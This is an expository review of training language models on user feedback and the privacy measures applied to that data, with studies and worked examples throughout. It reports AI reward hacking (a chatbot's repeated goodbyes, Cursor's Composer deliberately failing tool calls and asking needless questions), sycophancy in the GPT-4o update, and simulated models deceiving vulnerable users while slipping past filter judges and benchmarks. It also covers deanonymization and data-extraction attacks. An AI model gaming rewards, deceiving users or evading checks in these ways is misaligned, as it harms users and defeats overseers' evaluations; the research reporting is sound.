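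Response times could help identify reflexive approvals. Claude Code's optional tracing can record how long the agent waited for each permission decision, so a developer could give less weight to approvals that took half a second. A long wait is harder to interpret, since the user may have been reading the command or away from the computer.

Denials can also help people find dangerous actions to study. Anthropic built its set of 52 from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In the example with 100,000 commands, a reviewer would still have to judge each denial, but would find one dangerous command in about 220 denials, compared with one in 1,000 commands chosen at random.

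### Predicting a choice and learning what is safe

Individual permission choices are fairly predictable. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people who imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share with which tools. The researchers gave a language model each person's earlier choices, along with predictions based on people who had chosen similarly. The model predicted 85.1% of the remaining choices correctly, and was right on 94.4% of the quarter of predictions with the highest confidence.

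Always predicting "allow" would have scored 69%, because 5,244 of the 7,563 choices were approvals. The test also left out every answer in which the person wanted to be asked again next time, so it covered only their firmest choices. Even so, beating 69% shows that the choices follow patterns a model can learn.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses past approvals and denials to decide when a coding agent should ask the user. Five approvals of changes to one file make the agent less likely to ask about that file again, while denials make it more cautious. An overall approval rate of 90% or more also makes it check in less often. Claude Code's average approval rate of 97% would pass that threshold, even if many of those approvals came from fatigue. Hedwig keeps some limits that approvals cannot loosen. Its designers have tested it only on synthetic decisions. Salerno and colleagues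 warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

Predicting whether a user will approve an action can amount to learning what is safe, depending on the question. If an assistant asks whether it may give a shop the user's phone number, the right answer depends largely on the user's preference. But the user can be wrong about whether a command will destroy a company's database, because that is a question of fact.

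People make mistakes even about sharing their own data. In a quarter of Wu and colleagues' permission questions, the assistant requested data that the task didn't require. When participants believed this data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model that predicted their choices perfectly would share it just as often, and one that perfectly predicted the choices of Anthropic's testers would approve 86% of the dangerous commands.

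## What models learn from unprotected user feedback

A model that copied users' decisions would copy their mistakes. Training on feedback can take a model further, because it reinforces responses that people rate highly, including ones no user would have thought to ask for.

Several companies and research groups have trained models on user feedback without randomising the ratings or adding noise during training. Meta analysed its data without users' identities, but each response kept its link to the user's reaction. The faults in these models therefore come from the feedback or from the way developers turned it into a reward, not from privacy noise.

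### Better answers from ordinary conversations

Training on users' reactions can make a model more useful. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used no ratings and no reward model, only the message that the user sent next. They gave the model the same conversation again, this time including that later message, and measured how the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the original response changed. The training signal for the $i$-th token is

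$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave the token at first, and $q_i$ is its probability once the model has seen the user's next message. Training makes a token more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The surplus words become less likely in hindsight, so training discourages them. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities barely differ and the model learns almost nothing.

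The team trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a collection that earlier researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general response quality, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The model also improved at instruction following, creative writing, and hard mathematics and coding prompts. Training on randomly chosen WildChat conversations produced smaller gains and slightly lowered the mathematics and coding score, from 14.0 to 13.4.

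If the nurse from the earlier example replies that the paracetamol question is for a patient leaflet, the refusal will probably become less likely in hindsight, and training will weaken it. An angry demand that adds no information might have less effect, because the model that interprets it has already had safety training. But a false explanation could weaken the refusal as much as a true one. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless signals from adversarial ones, and their main benchmarks don't test refusals.

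*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports clear improvements from training on real conversations together with each user's longer history. User feedback evidently contains usable information about quality. Meta's experiment with heart reactions also measured the effect on refusals.

### Hearts, safety and repeated goodbyes

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot. All three weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3, but the weight of the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The team then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen groups of live users.

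| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 28 more per 100,000 responses. The users who gave them mostly seem to have liked the more cheerful tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

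At a weight of 0.1, the chatbot broke safety rules more often and refused harmless requests less often, as one would expect if users seldom give hearts to refusals. Both changes were small. Tripling the weight didn't increase either change, and Han and colleagues report no margins of error for these rates. All three versions also had a dedicated safety reward and trained on adversarial prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what a chatbot would learn from hearts alone.

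The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely to have one in the training data. The version with the strongest heart reward sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which matters for safety because such questions can reveal why someone wants a piece of information.

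More data would not have fixed this, because the reward model already predicted hearts very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. The lack of preference pairs was not a serious handicap either, since in a separate test on public data, a reward model trained on single responses was only 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs. But the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and the team considered it useful mainly for tone. A chatbot is therefore unlikely to learn from it which requests are dangerous.

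*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta has since used user traffic to train 15 generations of social chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight newly deployed models increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, with engagement depth rising by up to 19.4%. A conversation may be long because the chatbot was helpful or because it didn't stop when it should have.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

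OpenAI ran into a similar problem on a larger scale. In April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was its default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained its updates with several rewards at once, for qualities like correctness, helpfulness and safety. For the April update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The update also included other changes, some of them to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

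The combined model did well in most of OpenAI's own evaluations and then in an A/B test with a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) spoke to more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four of them said users in the test preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

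Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. This is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable numbers, and it decided in favour of the numbers.

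The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI found that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

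OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several of the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

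Hill and Valentino-DeVries state this more firmly, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But they also report that the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too, so the reward added in April can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs reward, which would have isolated the reward's effect.

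The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of signal as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs up during training, they will also favour it when they compare the finished models. OpenAI's release-blocking safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users, so they could miss cases where the model urges someone into an impulsive act even though that person requested nothing forbidden. OpenAI doesn't say whether the updated model also refused fewer dangerous requests.

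### How training enlarges a small preference

A slight preference for agreeable answers can have a large effect on a trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the best possible solution to the penalised training objective, the same one that DPO uses:

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{Z_k(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward, $k$ is the strength of training, and $Z_k(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's probability therefore grows exponentially with its reward.

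The same formula applies to refusals. Suppose that, for some dangerous prompt, every answer scores one point more than every refusal. Training then multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^k$. A model that originally answers 10% of the time will answer 23% of the time at $k=1$ and 69% of the time at $k=3$.

A model that almost always refuses is more stable. If it answers 0.1% of the time, training at $k=3$ raises that to only 2%. But developers repeat feedback training, and if each round starts from the previous model and the one-point gap remains, seven rounds at $k=1$ raise the rate from 0.1% to 52%. Real training only approximates this formula, and the gap may change between rounds, but the example shows how repeated training could erode a firm refusal without any single round looking alarming.

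Shapira and colleagues also tested how often reward models favour agreement with a mistake. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, then generated 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. Selecting the highest-scoring response from a larger set amplified the reward model's existing preference, making agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

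They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, because people tend to favour what they already believe. With user feedback, the same person nearly always does both. They did not test the conjecture, but a later study provides some relevant evidence.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguished appropriate agreement from sycophancy. A model should agree with a user who is right, so a preference for agreement isn't a fault in itself. They used a language model to grade responses in three sets of human judgments, and subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred response was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

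| Source of the judgments | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: paid crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena: visitors to a public site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. This is evidence against the explanation that models flatter people because human judges generally reward flattery. But in Chatbot Arena, the dataset closest to ordinary user feedback, voters clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims. That fits the conjecture about people judging responses to their own prompts, though the datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and participants.

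Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined these judgments without training a model on them. They point out that even well-founded approval could mislead a model. If most users in a dataset are right, the model may learn that agreement earns a reward, and then also agree with users who are wrong.

Sycophancy can also come from sources other than user feedback. The team trained a small Llama model with an AI judge instead of users. Instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for instructions that emphasised the opposite. The researchers had chosen values likely to show this effect. Across 14 finished models, placing a matching profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with no further training. OpenAI also saw cases where GPT-4o's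 memory made sycophancy worse, so removing the thumbs reward might not have been enough.

### Harm aimed at two users in a hundred

The April update flattered so many people that complaints arrived within days. Williams and colleagues studied models that treat most users well and harm a few, a problem that a developer would find much harder to notice.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that is small and old by current standards. Language models played the users and rated its responses, and the researchers repeated the rounds of KTO training until the ratings stopped improving. There were four kinds of conversation:

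| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking-assistance | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Action-advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, and will enjoy it at first | To leave out the risks |
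| Political-questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well except in some cases of action-advice. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful response as being for the user's own good.

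In these first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. For therapy-talk, the researchers then made a more realistic version in which as few as 2% did and the rest rewarded sound advice. Each conversation included background about the user, and for the 2% it suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice. The result also held when the background didn't describe the 2% as gullible.

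Ratings from the majority can't offset those from the 2% of users who are vulnerable, because the two groups rate different conversations. Training adjusts the model's response to each context, and only vulnerable users rate the conversations they have with it. Even if the model harmed every one of them, only 2% of all conversations would be harmful. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

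One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix public safety data into each round, up to 75% of the training examples. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, but it improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was gone.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. They tried giving the judge a simple question about harm, a set of written principles, or a five-point scale, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking-assistance task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage people from booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The judge often missed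 this.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge detected harmful responses well, but the model still learned to produce them after training only on borderline conversations that the judge had passed. Peng and colleagues used a language model to correct 572 labels in a fixed dataset. Here, the model changed after every round, so its behaviour could drift towards whatever the judge missed.

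The researchers simulated the users, designed their weaknesses, and call the action-advice setting unrealistic. Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, but the experiments did not include today's much stronger models. The results show that a few exploitable users can be enough to make a model harmful, provided the model can recognise them and the responses they reward come up during training.

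Some evidence suggests that real people reward AI systems that mislead them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. Their advice raised participants' odds of choosing an inferior option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. *Who's in Charge?* found high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations with Claude across all subject areas. Neither study trained a model on the ratings.

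### When holding back costs nothing

Feedback from users can also make a model hold back more. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, wanted its Tab model to interrupt programmers less often. The model suggests the next edit, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward in simplified form. An accepted suggestion earned 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

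$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$) but had fewer to reject.

This worked because the user could see the whole suggestion and was the person annoyed if it was unwanted, so rejections tracked almost exactly the annoyance that Cursor wanted to reduce. When a dangerous answer pleases the user, the user has no reason to reject it, and the harm doesn't show up in the feedback.

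Cursor later extended this approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it against benchmarks, and releases it if the results are good. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These are useful gains, but the company gives no margins of error, and neither figure measures whether the agent refused the right actions.

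The training also rewarded Composer for avoiding difficult work. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples couldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples. Any rule that removes conversations before training, including a privacy rule, could create the same loophole if the model's behaviour affects which ones are removed.

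Composer also learned to ask needless clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward but a question could not. Suppose a good edit gets a reward of 1, a bad edit −2, and a question 0. An edit with a 60% chance of being good has an expected reward of $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, so asking gets a higher reward, even when the request is clear and the programmer would rather see an attempt. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

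This resembles over-refusal. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, as refusing is when a request is dangerous, but Composer's reward favoured asking whenever an edit was risky. Tab's reward could safely score silence at zero because nobody had requested a suggestion. Composer's users had requested work, and its reward didn't count the time they lost when it asked a question instead. If a developer penalises harmful answers but scores every refusal at zero, the model can likewise avoid all penalties by refusing too much.

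Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live use, because users are trying to get something done and will object. That is plausible for a missing edit, which a programmer notices at once, but less so for flattery, which users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred.

The score for doing nothing also helps explain why Meta and Cursor had opposite problems. At Meta, a response without a heart scored zero, the lowest possible score, so a refusal did worse than any answer with some chance of a heart. For Cursor's Composer, doing nothing scored zero, which was better than the likely penalty for a risky edit. How a developer scores inaction can therefore push a model towards too few or too many refusals, even if users' opinions of those refusals are the same.

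## Removing identities, details and small groups from the data

Before training begins, a developer can make user feedback less revealing by deleting details from conversations, removing user IDs, leaving out people who haven't agreed to take part, and suppressing patterns that only a few people share. These steps don't require random noise, but each can change what a model learns from a user's rating of a refusal.

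### What an outsider can recover

A trained model can reveal whether a particular record was in its training data. Someone who already has the record can try to find out through a membership inference attack. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) introduced such an attack for preference pairs. It argued that DPO models are more vulnerable than models trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method, because DPO tends to overfit the preference data.

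In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) adapted the attack to a 2-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. They measured how far training had shifted the model towards the preferred response in a pair and away from the rejected one. DPO trains the model to make this shift, so a large shift suggests that the model was trained on that pair. Given one pair from the training data and one from outside it, the attack scored the training pair higher about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

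Adding synthetic examples that discouraged the model from disclosing identifiers lowered this to between 60% and 63%, though the reduction varied by type of data. The attack requires the model's exact probabilities before and after training, which chatbot users don't normally see.

Some models also reproduce their training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted open models with only the marker that starts a user's turn. Many of the outputs closely matched examples from the later stages of training. One was a maths question that differed from the original mainly in its multiple-choice options. A search for near-identical text would have missed at least nine tenths of the matches found by comparing meaning. The study covered example responses and reinforcement learning data, not preference pairs. The method doesn't directly work on closed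 models because their users can't control that marker.

If a conversation leaks, removing the user's name may not hide who they are. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed direct identifiers from the data of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. People who link to their real names are easier to find than most, and the agent could use their whole posting history. But the agent also appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from single interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publication.

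### Details that make a refusal right

The usual way to redact text is to have software mask the names of people, places and organisations. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested this on 143 transcripts of synthetic interviews based on real people, all of whom at least one AI model had already identified from the transcripts. After masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the transcripts from ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a length of time.

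Phrases like these can also determine whether a refusal is right. If the nurse had written "I'm updating the leaflet for our children's ward", that would have supplied the missing context but also narrowed down who was asking. Removing such a phrase to protect the nurse's identity may also remove the best evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

Even masking a name can remove the information a model needs to tell when it should refuse. Suppose one user asks for the address of a dental practice and another asks where a former partner now lives. If the software turns both requests into "What is [NAME]'s address?", the training data will contain the same prompt twice, correctly answered once and correctly refused once. If most such requests concern businesses, the model will learn to answer them all.

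Stronger redaction protects people better but removes more text. Wen and Li trained a small model to find the phrases that had helped attackers, then deleted those phrases. This removed 2.6% of the text and lowered the attackers' average success rate from 75% to 35%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked about as well, lowering the rate to 34%.

False details are especially risky in safety data. If a parent asks about a dose for a twelve-year-old and the software changes the age to two, the correct answer becomes dangerous but still has the parent's thumbs-up. Wen and Li warn that editing distinctive phrases can remove information important to the text's purpose. They did not train a model on the edited transcripts, so their results don't show how much such edits would harm refusals.

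A developer could reduce the damage by replacing details with categories, such as "a health worker" or "a private individual". Reviewers could also judge each refusal before redaction, so the label reflects the full conversation. But they would then have to read the private text, and the model would still train on a redacted prompt that may no longer contain the details that justified the label.

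### One ranking for two groups of users

When a developer removes user IDs, it can't tell whether 100 thumbs-down ratings came from 100 people or from one. It also can't tell whether a rating came from someone who dislikes every refusal or from someone who usually accepts them, though the second would be more informative. Without some way to group each person's records, the developer can't limit one user's influence or guarantee user-level privacy. Replacing each ID with a random code would solve these problems, but it would link a person's conversations, which makes the person easier to identify.

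Removing IDs can also hide disagreement between groups. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a case of hidden context, meaning information that affects people's judgments but that the reward model never receives. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of responses, standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that rewards a candidate for each rival it beats on a voter's list. In a form that gives the same ranking, the count for response $a$ is

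$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

where $n$ is the number of possible responses and $P(a \succ b)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen user prefers $a$ to $b$.

Suppose 80% of the people who ask how much paracetamol is dangerous are health professionals and 20% are in crisis. Assume, generously, that everyone prefers the response that would do them the most good. The numbers under each group show how much good or harm a response does:

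| Response | Professionals (80%) | People in crisis (20%) | Average benefit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3 | −20 | −1.6 | 0.80 |
| Careful partial answer | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The full answer has the worst average benefit but the highest Borda count, so the reward model would rank it first. It would still do so if the harm to people in crisis were a hundred times greater, because a comparison records which response someone preferred but not by how much. In this example, the full answer ranks first whenever professionals make up more than two thirds of the raters.

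If the developer knew which group each rating came from, they would see that professionals rank the full answer first and people in crisis rank the partial one first. But a model could use this information only if it could also tell the groups apart when answering, and someone in crisis may not say so, or may claim to be a nurse. When the prompt doesn't show which group the user belongs to, the partial answer is the best single response in this example. To choose it, the developer needs to know how badly the full answer harms the minority.

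Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on safety using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference pairs. For half of the pairs, annotators had chosen the more helpful response, and for the other half, the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, without indicating which instruction the annotators had followed. They then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful:

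| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness pairs only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful response higher for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, even though half its training data came from people asked to choose the more harmless response. For the last row, the researchers trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response, with a wide range when judgments conflict. They then used a score near the bottom of that range. This nearly halved how often the harmful response scored higher, with little loss of helpfulness.

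Cautious scoring suits private data because it needs no record of who made each judgment. But it responds to disagreement, whatever the cause, so a harmless answer that some users dislike could also get a low score. The results date from December 2023 and come from reward models, not finished chatbots. The hidden context was the annotators' instructions, and differences between users could be harder to detect, especially if the people a response harms rarely rate it.

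### Who is in the sample

Consent rules change each group's share of the data. In the paracetamol example, suppose there are 1,000 requests, 800 from professionals and 200 from people in crisis. Many professionals use an employer's account, which the developer excludes, so only a quarter of their requests enter the sample, compared with three quarters of those from people in crisis. The sample then contains 200 requests from professionals and 150 from people in crisis, so the professionals' share falls from 80% to 57%.

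That is below two thirds, so the careful partial answer now has the highest Borda count, 0.71 against 0.57 for the full answer. The reward model's top-ranked response has changed even though no user changed their opinion. This change happens to be an improvement, but if consent rules had instead left out more of the people in crisis, the full answer's lead would have grown.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups studied about 250,000 conversations each. The Claude Code sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. None of the samples included business customers on Team or Enterprise plans, or developers who connect their own software to Claude, so they omit many of the settings where an agent could damage a company's systems.

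Deletion also affects the sample. A developer that deletes conversations after a fixed period loses examples of dangers that arise only every few years. If people tend to delete the conversations they most regret, the remaining data will make the model's behaviour look better than it was.

### How Clio handles small groups

Some companies avoid studying individual conversations by summarising many at once. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this, now called Anthropic Insights but better known as Clio. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. The system groups similar answers into clusters and drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster, and another check removes any summary that contains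 private information.

A minimum cluster size protects people whose unusual requests might identify them, but it also hides rare dangers. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular way of poisoning someone. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 of them, too few to form their own cluster if the minimum were 50. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release separately, so the poisoning requests might end up in a larger cluster about household chemicals. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

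These protections can hinder safety work. When Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic used Clio to look for abuse, they switched off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff could trace the results to individual accounts. Their findings included coordinated groups, such as a network of accounts that generated spam for search engines.

Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its safety classifiers, by comparing how often they flagged the conversations in a cluster with how concerning a language model judged those conversations to be. The classifiers flagged too many requests for help with CVs, questions about computer security, and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. A developer could look for over-refusal by comparing refusal rates with the same judgments of concern. These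 are common topics, though, and the method relies on the language model's judgment of what is concerning.

Minimum sizes don't guarantee privacy either. Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders can sometimes work out a suppressed number from the others. If a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" and 29% "medium" on frustration, the remaining conversation must be "high". In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in a local copy of Clio and recovered medical details from up to 65% of the synthetic patient chats they targeted.

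Anthropic considers such an attack very difficult because the attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when the company would take its sample. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will also hide more rare behaviour.

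### Google's version with a formal guarantee

Google's Urania produces similar summaries with differential privacy. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe four steps:

1. The system converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It uses a differentially private method to find the centres of clusters, and assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
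3. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold. For the others, it counts keywords in a sample of conversations and adds noise to the counts.
4. A language model writes a summary from the most frequent keywords.

Knop and Liu (2025) point out in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the model that writes the summary never receives the conversations. It can't reveal a detail that the keywords don't contain, even if an attacker has planted instructions in a conversation. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google has since used Urania to study requests for image generation and editing.

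To measure what the guarantee costs, the researchers ran Urania on LMSYS conversations and checked how many topics from a non-private system's summaries it recovered. The values of ε below add up the budgets for its separate steps:

| Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No privacy limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. The first tightening of the setting, from 17 to 14, removed only 11% of the summaries but more than a third of the topics. Google's researchers suspect that the method systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which from their tests. Even the strongest setting provides only record-level privacy, where each conversation is one record.

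Language models acting as judges nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence about rare topics, because the researchers chose the conversations at random and most conversations are about common topics. When a judge scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

The evidence that Urania protects privacy better in practice is also modest. In a test of whether an attacker could tell that a sensitive conversation was in the data, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private system. Guessing would score 0.5. The stronger argument for Urania is its mathematical guarantee, which doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

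### From summaries to training examples

Neither system's summaries can directly replace rated conversations in training. DPO and KTO need the prompt, the exact response and a judgment of it. A summary such as "users ask for help with CVs and object to refusals" contains none of these.

To find out which topics attract mistaken refusals, a developer needs to know how topic, refusal and user reaction occur together, which separate lists of topics and counts of refusals don't show. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that releases a differentially private table of synthetic records, preserving many of the relationships between characteristics of the original conversations. Because private methods can miss uncommon categories, a language model also suggests categories from its general knowledge. On questions about WildChat data with definite answers, SHIP was on average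 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method. It could in principle show that users object more often to refusals about medicine doses than to refusals about explosives, provided both categories are common enough to be detected despite the noise added for privacy.

Even a clear pattern can mislead. In Anthropic's pilot, researchers at the University of Oxford found that refusals and disagreement by Claude were associated with pushback from users, which could happen whether or not the refusals were right. Anthropic (2026) adds that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic also warns researchers that cluster descriptions tend to overstate harm. Ordinary legal guidance, for example, may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Training a model to refuse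 everything in a cluster with that label would cause over-refusal.

Summaries are more useful for deciding what to test. If they suggest that a model refuses too many questions about medicine, the developer can write new prompts on the subject and ask experts which ones the model should answer. The developer can then use the experts' judgments as training labels without including any user's conversation in the training set.

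The method in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) keeps more of the users' own judgments. It groups private preference pairs by the kind of response people favoured and trains a differentially private reward model for each group. A language model then writes several responses to each public prompt, and the responses that one of the reward models scores highest and lowest form a new preference pair. This preserves some disagreement between users without recording who they are. At ε = 2, a small model trained on the synthetic pairs had a win rate of 56% on a test of general response quality, compared with 37% for one trained on real pairs. Some of the gain may come from the quality of the language model's responses and not from the users' preferences.

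The method discards groups with too few examples, which helps limit the privacy loss. It also takes all its prompts from public data. If a new kind of dangerous request appears only in private conversations, the synthetic data will contain no example of it, and the method may also discard the judgments of the few people who encountered it.

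## Randomising individual labels

Randomised response keeps every rating but makes each one unreliable, whereas redaction, consent rules and minimum group sizes protect people by leaving something out. Stanley Warner proposed the method in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. To protect the nurse's thumbs-down, the nurse's phone would usually send the real rating but sometimes, at random, send the opposite. Anyone who later saw the rating could not be sure whether it was the real one.

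### How often to flip

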